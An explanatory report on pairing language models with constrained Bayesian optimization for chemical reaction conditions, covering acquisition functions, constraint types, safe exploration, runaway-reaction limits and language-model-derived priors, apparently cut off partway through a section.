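# Language Models as Candidate Generators in Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Chemistry

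## What does a Bayesian optimizer do in chemistry, and what can a language model add?

Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose expensive experiments, one at a time or in batches. Chemists use it to find reaction conditions that give a high yield (the share of the starting material that becomes the wanted product) without testing every combination. Some research groups now pair it with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, including chemistry. The language model supplies chemical knowledge, and the optimizer makes the final choice from a stated set of permitted conditions. This restriction is attractive for safety because a bad suggestion from the language model should, at worst, lower the yield. Whether that is true depends on the details of both tools.

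### Reaction conditions as a search problem

Some settings of a reaction are continuous, such as temperature, time and catalyst loading (the amount of catalyst relative to the starting material). Others are choices from a list, such as the solvent, the base and the ligand, which binds to a metal catalyst and tunes its behaviour. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 ligands, 4 nickel precatalysts, 4 bases, 10 solvents, 3 co-solvents and 5 temperatures for a single nickel-catalysed coupling, which makes 120,000 possible reactions. Excluding those in which the temperature exceeded the solvent's boiling point left 88,000. A plate of 96 miniature reactions run by a robot covers about 0.1% of these.

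Experiments also take time and money. In materials research, which has much the same problem, Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* that one round takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. Chemists have traditionally saved experiments by varying one setting at a time. According to *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future*, this has proven effective but overlooks interactions between variables. Molins, Fernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of a Suzuki Coupling for the Industrial Synthesis*, found such an interaction while optimizing the synthesis of an intermediate for blood-pressure drugs. A large excess of ligand sharply cut the yield, but only when the temperature was too low. A chemist who fixed the temperature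 before tuning the ligand could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

In the nickel campaign, two plates that chemists designed by intuition reached a yield of about 5%, measured by chromatography. The algorithmic campaign reached 76%. The statistical model accounts for only part of that gain, because the first algorithmic plate, which spread its 96 reactions evenly over the search space, already contained a reaction with a 51% yield.

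### The loop

The search space, written X, is the set of conditions the optimizer may choose from. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the typical search space as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, which makes it easy to check whether a condition belongs to it.

The loop starts from a handful of finished experiments. A surrogate, the statistical model that stands in for the real reaction, then predicts the yield of every untried condition in X and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any data arrive it has a prior mean m(x) for each condition x and a kernel k(x, x′), a formula that makes the yields of similar conditions strongly correlated. Bayes' rule turns this prior and the measured yields y into a normal distribution for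 each untried condition. For noise-free measurements its mean and variance are

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, D) K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, D) K⁻¹ k(D, x)

where D stands for the conditions already tested, m inside the bracket for their prior means, and K for the table of kernel values between them. In words, the mean is a compromise between the prior and an estimate from the data, and the variance is the prior variance less whatever the experiments have removed. A 95% interval for the yield runs from 1.96 standard deviations below the mean to 1.96 above it. The interval shrinks to nothing at a tested condition and widens with distance from it. Once the kernel is fixed, the measured yields do not appear in the second formula at all, so σ(x) depends on where the laboratory has looked and not on what it found there.

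An acquisition function then condenses mean and standard deviation into one score for how useful it would be to try x. Two of the commonest are the upper confidence bound,

UCB(x) = μ(x) + β σ(x),

and expected improvement, the average amount by which x would beat the best yield so far, y\*, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − y\*) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − y\*) / σ(x).

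Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution, and β is a positive number that the user sets. A larger β shifts the search toward conditions where the surrogate's predictions are more uncertain.

Suppose the best yield so far is 77%. Condition A is close to that run, and the surrogate predicts a mean yield of 78% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Condition B is far from everything tested, with a predicted mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 points. With β = 2, the upper confidence bound is 82 for A and 86 for B, so the laboratory runs B. (With β below about 1.3, it would run A.) Expected improvement is 1.4 percentage points for A and 0.8 for B, so under that rule the laboratory runs A. Both formulas are standard, and both are based only on predicted yield, so B's scores would be the same even if the reaction had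 to run at 145 °C in a pressurized tube.

The optimizer picks the condition with the highest score,

x_next = argmax over x in X of the acquisition function,

the laboratory runs it, the result joins the data, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out or the yield stops improving. This maximization searches X and nothing else, so no condition outside X can come out of it. That is the whole mechanical basis for trusting the optimizer's limits. It does not extend to the first few experiments, however, because somebody or something has to choose those before the loop can begin. In the algorithm as Yu and colleagues write it, the starting points must come from X, but that is an instruction to whoever implements it and not a consequence of the arithmetic.

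### The cold start

With no data, the surrogate is the same as its prior. Under the usual constant prior mean, every condition has the same predicted yield and the same uncertainty, so the acquisition function is flat. This is the cold start problem, and the common remedy is to use part of the budget to test points spread evenly over X. With six variables, testing just a high and a low value of each in every combination takes 64 runs. Molins and colleagues ran a carefully chosen 16 of those 64 before their optimizer proposed anything.

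A published test space, the running example from here on, shows how much a cold start can hurt an optimizer. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) built it in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* to test an optimizer controlled by a language-model agent. It simulates a continuous-flow reactor, in which reagents flow through a heated tube, and has the same six variables for each of four well-known reactions. We use two of them here: the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which runs in a mixture of water and the solvent tetrahydrofuran (THF), and the Grignard reaction, whose magnesium reagent must stay dry.

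| Variable | Range in X | Best value, Suzuki | Best value, Grignard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 150 °C | 70 °C | 5 °C |
| Pressure | 1 to 10 bar | 1.5 bar | 1.5 bar |
| Catalyst loading | 0.1 to 10 mol% | 3.5 mol% | 0.5 mol% |
| Residence time | 1 to 180 min | 180 min | 180 min |
| pH | 6 to 13 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Water fraction of solvent | 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0 |

The reactions are simulated with a formula that multiplies one factor for each variable and another for the interaction between temperature and water. Yields are at most 95% for the Suzuki coupling and 80% for the Grignard reaction. Because the factors multiply, one badly wrong setting is enough to ruin a run, and most combinations of settings yield almost nothing. Each method had 40 runs. With evenly spread points alone, the median best yield over ten repetitions never exceeded about 4% for the Grignard reaction. Ax, a widely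 used Bayesian optimizer that began with five such points, ended about 7 percentage points short of the optimum for the Grignard reaction and 1.3 short for the Suzuki coupling, but it was slow because it had to find the high-yield region from scratch.

### Why chemical text may help

Chemists deal with the cold start by reading the literature. The campaign in *Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes via defluorinative C–C bond formation* started from conditions drawn from the literature and experience rather than random ones. A language model trained on the same literature can, in principle, suggest starting conditions in seconds. In the running example, the description of the Grignard reaction mentions "anhydrous ether" but gives no target values for any of the six variables. A Gaussian process treats the water fraction like any other number between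 0 and 1, while a model that has learned how chemists use the word "anhydrous" can already rule out nearly all of that range.

There is direct evidence that language models hold usable knowledge of this kind, though it is uneven. In *Distilling and Exploiting Quantitative Insights from Large Language Models*, Patel, Moayedpour and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, close to 8,000 questions on each of six reaction datasets. Each question described two experiments and asked which would give the higher yield. The model answered correctly 56% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This modest accuracy still improved the optimizer's first choice of experiment, and it helped the search as a whole on four of the six datasets. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) describe a stronger laboratory result in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction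 prediction to automation*. Chemma, a language model fine-tuned on chemical reactions, was combined with Bayesian optimization and found a suitable ligand and solvent for a previously unreported Suzuki coupling within 15 runs, with an isolated yield of 67%. They warn that such a result comes from the combination and cannot simply be credited to the language model.

A language model's knowledge from text still needs to be combined with an optimizer, at least for continuous variables. On the running example, a method that let a language model propose every experiment without a surrogate started well but stalled 25 to 39 points below the optimum, depending on the reaction. Brunzema's hybrid, which used both a language model and a surrogate, finished within 2 points of the optimum on all four reactions. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from real reaction data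 in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*. They recommend language models for large spaces of listed choices on a tight budget, and Bayesian optimization for continuous variables and unfamiliar chemistry.

The running example somewhat favors the language model, because its designers placed each optimum where a textbook would put it. Real reactions follow the textbook less reliably. In the nickel campaign, Sin and colleagues expected the ligand to matter most, as it typically does in couplings, but found that the choice of precatalyst mattered far more. A language model trained on the same literature would probably have started with the same mistaken expectation.

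### Where the model can enter

A language model can be used in six places in the loop. It can supply features, the numerical descriptions of molecules from which the kernel computes similarity, as in *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (Ranković, Griffiths and Schwaller, 2025). It can supply a prior that favours some regions of X, which is how Patel's group used their survey. It can also act as the surrogate, suggest starting points, suggest candidates in later rounds, and write or edit the limits of X.

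*ChemBOMAS* (2025), which describes one such hybrid, warns that hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce, can mislead the search. Their effect depends heavily on where they enter, since a wrong feature distorts scores inside X, while a wrong limit changes X itself. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier hybrids for using the language model only once, at the start, or for letting the acquisition function override it later. That may be a weakness for efficiency, but the override is attractive for safety, although it comes too late for any starting experiment that the laboratory has already run.

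### The envelope, and three ways to fail

The limits of a search space are often only guesses about where the best yield lies. Molins and colleagues treated theirs that way, widening a variable's range when the optimizer kept it at the edge for more than two rounds. That is sensible for a guess but not for a safety limit, and the software stores both as a pair of numbers. To keep them distinct, this report uses "safety envelope" for the set of conditions that responsible people approved for running before the campaign. The safety envelope equals X only if someone has set X to match it.

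Suppose a laboratory wants to carry out the Suzuki reaction from the running example. THF boils at about 66 °C at atmospheric pressure, yet the box includes 150 °C at 1 bar. (Molins's group, who worked between 50 and 70 °C, fitted a pressure regulator to keep their THF liquid.) The laboratory's safety reviewers therefore approve only temperatures up to 80 °C at pressures of at least 3 bar, and leave the other four ranges unchanged. The formula gives its highest yield at 70 °C and 1.5 bar, where the pressure is too low to be approved.

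Loading the published box as X anyway is a set-up error, and the optimizer may well then choose 120 °C at 1 bar even without a language model. If X matches the envelope and the language model proposes 110 °C as a starting point, that is an out-of-space suggestion, which is harmless as long as the software discards it. If the laboratory runs it, the result is a leak, meaning an experiment outside the envelope that came from the language model's output. It is also a leak if the language model's output loosens the envelope itself, for example by raising the approved temperature from 80 to 120 °C, even if no experiment has been run yet.

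The Grignard reaction shows a different kind of failure. Grignard reagents react violently with water, giving off heat and often flammable gas. Brunzema and colleagues describe the case as "rigorously anhydrous", but their shared box allows a water fraction of up to 1. This is harmless in a simulation, where water only lowers the yield. But if a laboratory approved the same box for a real reactor, a run with half the solvent replaced by water would pass every check. This is an uncovered hazard, meaning a dangerous condition inside the search space that no constraint excludes. Some types of constraint could have excluded it before the run. For example, Sin and colleagues note that software can filter out the unsafe combination of sodium hydride and the solvent DMSO in advance, but this requires someone to think of the rule first.

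When a language model suggests candidates to an optimizer, can its output lead to an experiment outside the optimizer's limits, or to a change in the limits themselves? If neither happens, how dangerous are the experiments that the limits already allow?

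## What do an optimizer's constraints guarantee about hazards?

Software for Bayesian optimization offers three kinds of constraint, which provide very different guarantees. A known constraint is a rule on conditions that a program can check before the run, such as a maximum temperature for each solvent. An outcome constraint limits something the laboratory measures, such as the peak temperature inside the reactor, so the optimizer has to predict it and will sometimes be wrong. Safe optimization also limits a measured outcome, but it is designed never to break the limit, even while the optimizer is still learning which conditions are dangerous. All three work without a language model, and adding one does not fix their weaknesses.

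### Known constraints

A box limits each variable separately, so it can't express the many rules in chemistry where one variable's limit depends on another. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, use the example of a reaction that can run in water or THF. The temperature should stay below 100 °C in water and below 66 °C in THF. An optimizer that stores only one range per variable will allow up to 100 °C for both solvents, so it could choose THF at 95 °C. Most optimization software at the time, including the group's own program, Gryffin, could not express such a rule.

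They extended Gryffin so that the user can supply a function c(x), which labels each condition as feasible or infeasible. The optimizer then solves

x_next = argmax over x in X of the acquisition function, subject to c(x) = feasible.

Evaluating c(x) requires no experiment, so the program can check thousands of candidates between two experiments. Gryffin first draws random conditions from X and discards those that break the rule. It then improves the rest step by step. In one version, a candidate stops moving when its next step would break the rule. The other version uses a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidates. If a new candidate breaks the rule, the program moves it back to the boundary of the allowed region by repeatedly halving the distance between an allowed point and a forbidden one. As long as the code is correct, neither version can propose a forbidden condition, however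 badly the surrogate predicts the yield.

This guarantee applies only to hard constraints. Hickman and colleagues contrast them with soft constraints, which discourage the optimizer from choosing some conditions but still allow it to choose any condition in X. Soft constraints can speed up a search, but they don't work as safety limits.

In tests on eight mathematical functions, each repeated 100 times, every method, even random search, obeyed the constraints because the filter alone ensures compliance. The first of two chemistry studies simulated a flow reactor that attaches small organic groups to C60, a ball-shaped carbon molecule used in solar cells. The temperature could range from 100 to 150 °C, and each of two pumps could deliver up to 200 microlitres per minute. The combined flow had to stay between 10 and 310 microlitres per minute, and neither flow could be more than twice the other.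 About 40% of the possible pump settings meet these constraints. Gryffin obeyed them throughout its 100 simulated experiments and cut the cost of reagents faster than the other methods.

The second study searched 1,408 candidate molecules for use in batteries. The constraint allowed only molecules for which a machine-learning model predicted a probability above 0.9 that a synthesis-planning program would find a route. That left 959 for Gryffin to choose from. Some of these may still be impossible to make, because the constraint relies on a prediction. Similarly, an optimizer that perfectly followed a filter based on predicted hazard scores could still select a hazardous molecule that the filter had wrongly allowed.

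The method's known limitations mostly affect efficiency. If less than about 1% of X is feasible, the program wastes most of its random draws, and if the feasible region has a large part and a tiny separate part, it may never sample the tiny one. It doesn't propose a forbidden condition in either case. The genetic version raises a greater safety concern because it samples close to the boundary by design. With a limit of 66 °C for THF, a set point of 65.9 °C passes the check, but a thermostat that overshoots by one degree would bring the solvent to a boil. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to include a margin for such errors in the limit.

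### Filters in real campaigns

Laboratories already use boiling-point rules. In their nickel campaign, Sin and colleagues applied the rule by writing the search space as a finite list and deleting the forbidden combinations, so the acquisition function scored only the remaining ones. The group later used the same filtered list for another nickel-catalysed coupling, a step in the synthesis of a drug ingredient.

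Filters for incompatible reagents, such as sodium hydride and DMSO, work the same way, but it is less clear how often they remove anything in practice. For a palladium-catalysed reaction, Sin's group combined 80 ligands, 3 precatalysts, 11 base systems and 15 solvents. They report 39,600 conditions, which is every possible combination, so they removed no pairs. Perhaps none of the pairs was dangerous, but we cannot tell from the total whether anyone checked.

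When pressure is also a variable, as in the running example, a boiling-point rule has to account for it. Pure THF boils at 66 °C at atmospheric pressure but at a little over 100 °C at 3 bar, so the exact limit is a curve. The laboratory's reviewers avoided the curve by approving only temperatures up to 80 °C at pressures of at least 3 bar. This rule excludes some harmless conditions, such as 40 °C at 1 bar, but it is easy to check and keeps the temperature more than 20 degrees below the boiling point.

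Safety limits can also exclude the best results. *Utopia Point Bayesian Optimization Finds Condition-Dependent Selectivity for N-Methyl Pyrazole Condensation* describes a reaction with methylhydrazine, a toxic and flammable liquid, that can give two slightly different products. Before turning to Bayesian optimization, the chemists had found that 20 equivalents of methylhydrazine (20 molecules for each molecule of starting material) gave 98% conversion and a 97:3 ratio in favour of one product. They nevertheless capped the amount at 5 equivalents for the optimizer, because a large excess can be hazardous at the scale of process chemistry. The cap ruled out their three best results for that product. The danger arises at a larger scale than that of the experiments, so the optimizer could not have learned this limit from its own data, and people who knew how the reaction would eventually be used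 had to supply it.

### Outcome constraints

Some limits cannot be written as rules on reaction conditions, because nobody knows in advance which conditions will break them. For example, a laboratory may want the peak temperature inside the reactor to stay below 100 °C. Setting the heating jacket to 70 °C does not guarantee this, because the reaction also releases heat, and the amount depends on all the other settings.

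Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, handle this by fitting one surrogate to the objective and another to the constrained outcome. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, developed a closely related method independently. If the second surrogate predicts a peak temperature with mean μ_c(x) and standard deviation σ_c(x), the probability of staying below a limit T_max is

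P(feasible at x) = Φ((T_max − μ_c(x)) / σ_c(x)).

The acquisition function is the expected improvement multiplied by this probability:

EIC(x) = EI(x) × P(feasible at x).

With several limits, the optimizer multiplies expected improvement (EI) by the probability of satisfying each one. EI measures improvement over the best yield so far, counting only conditions that satisfy the limits.

An optimizer might compare two conditions under a peak temperature limit of 100 °C. Condition A has an expected improvement of 10 percentage points and a predicted peak of 95 °C with a standard deviation of 20 °C, so its probability of staying below the limit is about 0.6. Condition B has an expected improvement of 5 points and a predicted peak of 67 °C with the same standard deviation, so its probability is 0.95. Multiplying expected improvement by this probability gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 4.75,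 so the laboratory runs A, with a 40% chance of exceeding 100 °C. A would still score higher if its probability of staying below the limit were 0.48, which would make a violation more likely than not.

The formula for constrained expected improvement follows correctly from counting the improvement as zero whenever a run breaks the limit and assuming that the errors in the yield and constraint surrogates are independent. It therefore scores a violation the same as a run that fails to improve the yield. That is reasonable for a limit on product purity, since an impure batch is just a wasted run, but not for a limit whose violation could burst the reactor.

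The laboratory could penalize violations more heavily by subtracting C percentage points for each one. A would then score 6 − 0.4C and B would score 4.75 − 0.05C, so B would score higher once C exceeded about 3.6. But someone would have to decide how many points of yield to subtract for a burst reactor, and any finite penalty would still permit violations when the expected improvement was high enough.

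At least one hybrid with a language model already uses this standard method. In Brunzema and colleagues' system, the optimizer first ignores the objective and looks for the condition most likely to satisfy the limits. Once it has found a feasible result, it switches to a version of constrained expected improvement. This start is cautious, but the optimizer still learns where the limits are by running experiments that may violate them.

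### How often learned constraints fail

*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such methods run infeasible experiments. It studied a harder version of the problem, in which an experiment that breaks the constraint, such as a failed synthesis, provides no yield measurement, only the fact that it failed. A Gaussian process classifier learns from the successes and failures to estimate the probability that each untried condition is feasible. The optimizer can multiply the acquisition function by that probability, as above, or consider only conditions whose probability exceeds a threshold.

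The table gives the percentage of experiments that broke the constraint. The test surfaces are four mathematical functions of two continuous variables. The perovskites are 1,276 candidate solar-cell materials, of which only 111 are stable. The kinase inhibitors are 270 possible drug molecules, about a fifth of which cannot be made.

| Strategy | Four test surfaces (range) | Perovskites | Kinase inhibitors |
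|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28–56% | 90% | 27% |
| Multiply by probability | 6–50% | 85% | 28% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 9–84% | 84% | 29% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 9–50% | 75% | 28% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 7–16% | 79% | 20% |

Many experiments failed even with the strictest threshold, 0.8. At that threshold, each experiment can have up to a 20% chance of breaking the constraint if the classifier is right, and ten independent experiments with a 20% risk each would have an 89% chance of at least one failure. The classifier can also be wrong, especially early on, when it has seen few failures. The strict threshold also slowed the search. For the kinase inhibitors, it meant testing 16% of the candidates before finding the best one, compared with 8% for a strategy that ignored feasibility.

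In the second row, the optimizer broke the constraint in 50% of experiments, compared with 45% for random choice. The best feasible results on that surface lie along the edge of the forbidden region, so the optimizer searched near the edge and had to locate it by crossing it. The same could easily happen in chemistry, since heating a reaction often speeds it up until something goes wrong.

When Hickman's group implemented the multiplying strategy, they capped the probability at 0.5 before multiplying, so a condition with a 51% chance of being feasible received the same weight as one with a 99% chance. They found that this kept the search from getting trapped in regions the classifier had already labeled safe. The cap also makes the strategy riskier than the formula suggests. In the example above, condition A would score 5 and condition B 2.5, which widens the lead of A, the riskier experiment.

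On the test surfaces, an optimizer that ignored failed experiments broke the constraint 63% to 94% of the time. A failure returned no yield, so the surrogate did not change and the optimizer proposed the same condition again. In a laboratory, such an optimizer could repeat an accident because the first one produced no usable measurement.

In *Anubis*, Hickman and colleagues explicitly assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic". They recommend a threshold near 0.8 for the most inconvenient violations, such as damage that requires instrument repairs or the preparation of dangerous substances. A 20% chance of failure may be acceptable for the repairs, but a safety reviewer would probably not accept it for the dangerous substances.

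### Safe optimization

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses problems in which every experiment must meet a safety threshold. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a safe seed, a set of one or more conditions already known to be safe. It then expands this set, adding a condition only when the data and a smoothness assumption together show that it is safe.

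Let s(x) be the safety margin at condition x, here the number of degrees by which the peak temperature stays below its limit. The surrogate gives a confidence interval for s(x), and SafeOpt uses the pessimistic end of it, the lower confidence bound l(x). The smoothness assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, a number that caps how fast the margin can change from one condition to another. A new condition x′ joins the safe set if, for some condition x already in the set,

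l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two.

Suppose a reaction's peak temperature must stay below 100 °C and the laboratory has already run it with the jacket at 60 °C. The confidence interval for the peak at that setting has an upper end of 88 °C, so the certified margin is 12 °C. If each additional degree in the jacket can raise the peak by at most 1.5 °C, a step of 8 °C could use up the whole margin (8 × 1.5 = 12). SafeOpt may therefore try any jacket temperature up to 68 °C. If a run at 68 °C then leaves a certified margin of 4 °C, the next step can be at most 2.7 °C. The steps get smaller as the reaction approaches the limit.

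Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers conditions that could still be the best and conditions where a good result would allow the set to grow. Of these, it runs the one with the widest confidence interval. The original algorithm uses one function as both the objective and the safety measure, so a reactor would need an extended version with separate surrogates for yield and peak temperature.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user can set close to 1, no experiment in the whole campaign breaks the limit. This guarantee is far stronger than anything constrained expected improvement offers, but it assumes that the seed is safe, L is a true upper bound, the kernel suits the function, and the measurement noise is limited.

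Later work dropped the most awkward of these assumptions, the Lipschitz constant. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applies the idea to small flying robots, counts a setting as safe if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold. The interval extends two standard deviations on each side of the predicted mean. If the model is correct, a setting right at the edge has about a 2% chance of being unsafe, but this applies to each setting separately, not to the whole campaign. The algorithm spends many of its trials on the boundary of the safe set because the most uncertain safe settings usually lie there. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also works directly from the surrogate's predictions, on the grounds that assumptions such as the Lipschitz constant add another critical parameter for the user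 to set.

An optimizer that drops the Lipschitz constant L, which is hard to know, still relies on an assumption about how quickly the outcome can change. The kernel now encodes that assumption. If the kernel implies that the outcome changes more smoothly than it does, the confidence intervals are too narrow, and the optimizer will certify unsafe conditions as safe.

### Why runaway reactions break the assumptions

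Thermal runaway happens when a reaction produces heat faster than the reactor can remove it. As a rule of thumb, the rate of a reaction, and therefore of its heat release, doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. Cooling through the reactor wall increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. Above a critical temperature, cooling can no longer balance the heat released, and the mixture gets hotter until the reagents run out or the equipment fails.

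The Lipschitz constant is therefore hard to verify, because the slope is gentle where it is safe to measure and very steep near the critical point. In the example above, suppose the peak temperature rises by 1.5 degrees per °C up to a jacket temperature of 64 °C, and by 6 degrees per °C after that. Starting from a peak of 88 °C, raising the jacket to 68 °C would bring the peak to 118 °C, which is 18 degrees over the limit. SafeOpt would have certified this run, and every earlier measurement would have been consistent with the assumed slope. A much larger L would help, but with L = 6 the first step could be only 2 °C, and no number of runs in the gentle region would establish that 6 is large enough.

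The usual kernels assume that the function varies about equally quickly everywhere. As a result, many measurements that vary smoothly at low temperatures make the surrogate more confident that the function is also smooth at high temperatures, even if it isn't.

Some reactions also violate the assumption about noise. Grignard reagents, for example, form when an organic halide reacts with magnesium, and the reaction sometimes takes a while to start, which is why the description in the running example includes a trace of iodine. If the halide keeps flowing in before the reaction begins, it accumulates and can then react all at once. Two runs with identical settings could therefore have very different peak temperatures, while the theory allows only for small, well-behaved measurement errors.

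One uneventful run is not enough to verify the seed, because safety also depends on scale. A large vessel has less wall area for each litre of mixture than a small one, so it cools more slowly. A reaction that is safe in a few millilitres may run away in a hundred litres under the same conditions. If scale is not one of the variables in X, the surrogate cannot represent this difference. Laboratories can measure the heat of a reaction outside the optimizer, by calorimetry, which would give a much better basis for choosing the seed and L.

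Another difficulty is that the expansion rule needs a distance between conditions, and none is obvious for choices from a list, such as solvents or ligands. A laboratory could calculate one from molecular properties, but it would then have to show that solvents with similar properties also carry similar hazards. That assumption is risky because DMSO reacts dangerously with sodium hydride, while other solvents of similar polarity may not.

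### A box is not a hazard model

The running example's box, which permits water in a Grignard reaction, shows how much a search space can leave out. In the appendix that describes their simulator, Brunzema and colleagues give the main factor by which water changes the yield:

f_w = exp(−½ ((w − μ_w) / σ_w)²),

where w is the water fraction, μ_w is its best value and σ_w sets how quickly the yield falls away from it. For the Grignard reaction μ_w is 0, so the factor is 1 for a dry solvent and decreases as water is added. The yield is the simulator's sole output. It calculates no heat, gas or pressure, so a user could not even add an outcome constraint on peak temperature without building a new simulator.

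Other parts of the box do not fit the Grignard reaction either. It includes the pH of the aqueous phase, which a dry reaction does not have. It also allows 150 °C at 1 bar, well above the boiling point of diethyl ether (about 35 °C), a common solvent for these reactions.

In a real reactor, an optimizer using this box would combine Grignard reagent and water almost immediately. Of five starting points spread evenly over the box, about four would have a water fraction above 0.2. Even a fraction of 0.02 is enough to destroy all the reagent and release all the heat of that reaction. A litre of water contains about 55 moles, so a solvent with 2% water contains about 1.1 moles per litre. Grignard solutions commonly contain about 1 mole of reagent per litre, and each molecule of reagent consumes one molecule of water.

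Constrained expected improvement would not prevent this, because it would need wet runs to learn that they were hot. SafeOpt could start from a dry seed, but dry runs don't show how steeply the temperature rises with water, so someone would have to supply that slope from chemical knowledge. A known constraint is much simpler. Gryffin's constraint function cannot handle the rule "no water" for a continuous variable, because the rule is an equality (w = 0), but the laboratory can fix the water fraction at zero and remove it from the search. This requires someone to compare the box with the reaction's chemistry before the first run. A language model might make that comparison too, though letting it write the limits creates its own risks.

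## Can a language model push the optimizer out of bounds by shaping its preferences?

In the most cautious hybrids, the language model only changes the scores or narrows the set of conditions that the optimizer compares. The optimizer still chooses the experiment by picking the highest score in a fixed search space. As long as the software keeps to that space, the language model's output cannot lead to an experiment outside it. However, the output can make the optimizer choose dangerous experiments within the space sooner, and it can make a learned safety limit look better supported than it is.

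### Why the choice stays inside the search space

Let X be the search space, fixed before the campaign. In each round the software searches some non-empty subset S of X, which may be X itself. Let s(x) be the score of condition x after the language model has had its influence, whether through a prior, invented data or anything else. The optimizer picks

x_next = argmax over x in S of s(x).

The point x_next maximizes s over S, so it is in S and therefore in X, which contains S. This holds even if the language model's advice is absurd or malicious, because the argument uses no property of s. It also holds in every round, because X does not change. If the laboratory has set X equal to its safety envelope, x_next is in the envelope too. With a known constraint, the same proof works for the part of X that satisfies it.

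In the running example, the safety reviewers approved temperatures up to 80 °C. Even if a language model put all its preference weight on 110 °C, the optimizer would still choose 80 °C or less.

The proof applies only if S is a subset of X in the actual software. If the language model's output defines S, the program has to intersect that output with X and needs a sensible rule for an empty result. For example, if the model recommends 100 to 120 °C and that range lies entirely outside the envelope, a program that then searches all of X keeps the guarantee, while one that searches the recommended range loses it. *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery* (Chen, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) uses a safe pattern. Its program selects two groups from the same fixed list of candidates, one using classifiers trained on language-model features and the other by clustering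 with a language model, and evaluates the best-scoring molecule in their overlap.

### Priors that fade

A simple way to use an opinion about where the best conditions lie is to multiply it into the score. πBO, which Hvarfner and colleagues published in 2022 to make use of experts' beliefs, chooses

x_next = argmax over x in X of α(x) · π(x)^(β/n),

where α is the usual acquisition function, π(x) is the expert's probability that x is the best condition, n is the number of the round, and β sets how long the opinion lasts. Suppose the expert thinks condition A is 100 times as likely as condition B to be the best. With β = 10, this multiplies A's score relative to B's by 100 in round 10, but only by about 3 in round 40. The measured yields gradually take over. A prior of exactly zero never fades, however, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

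Patel and colleagues found that surveys of human chemists gave too few answers, of too low a quality, to build such a prior, so they surveyed a language model instead. Its answers to the thousands of either-or questions described earlier were comparisons, and the optimizer needed numbers. The group therefore fitted a second Gaussian process, the utility function g(x), on the assumption that

P(model prefers A to B) = Φ((g(A) − g(B)) / (√2 σ)),

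where σ measures how inconsistent the answers are. Fitting g to all the answers places every condition on a single scale. The correlation between utility and measured yield ranged from 0.22 to 0.67 across the six datasets. When the group asked the model to predict yields directly for one of the datasets, its answers had no positive correlation with the real ones.

In several datasets, the utilities separated good clusters of conditions from bad ones but ranked the conditions within a cluster poorly. Patel's group therefore ignored the exact values and used a percentile cut-off, so π(x) is in effect 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. According to the group's supporting information, the optimizer can choose only from the top 15% of conditions for the first 30 experiments. For the next ten, it excludes only the bottom 15%, and after that it can choose from all of X. This schedule limits the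 harm if the language model wrongly places the best condition below the cut-off.

They tested the method by replaying finished experiments, with 50 repeats per dataset. Five datasets cover Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, which join carbon to nitrogen, and contain 792 experiments each. The sixth covers a direct arylation, which joins two carbon atoms, and contains 1,728. On two of the coupling datasets, the cut-off reduced the average number of experiments needed to find the best yield from 32 to 13 and from 22 to 11. On a third, it reduced the number needed to come within 1% of the best yield from 19 to 9. The other two coupling datasets showed no significant difference. For the arylation, the number fell from 89 to 33. The arylation result is the most convincing because the group had tuned the schedule only on the coupling datasets.

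In the two most successful coupling datasets, the optimizer typically found the best conditions long before the restriction loosened, so the language model had in effect determined which 119 of the 792 experiments the optimizer could consider during the whole search. The model therefore has a lot of influence, but it can only remove conditions from X. The first experiment is also chosen at random from the retained part of X, so a slight extension of the membership proof covers the entire campaign.

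### A new opinion in every round

A single survey cannot take account of the results that come in later. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* describes a method called LGBO, which asks the language model again after each experiment. The prompt contains the bounds of the variables, the results so far and the model's previous reasoning. The model replies with a preferred point or box-shaped region and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The program then raises the surrogate's mean:

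μ_new(x) = μ(x) + λ Σ a_g k(x, x_g),

where the x_g are points spread over the preferred region, the a_g are their weights, and k is the surrogate's covariance between two conditions. The program chooses λ so that the predicted average over the region rises by c standard deviations of that average. The surrogate's uncertainties do not change.

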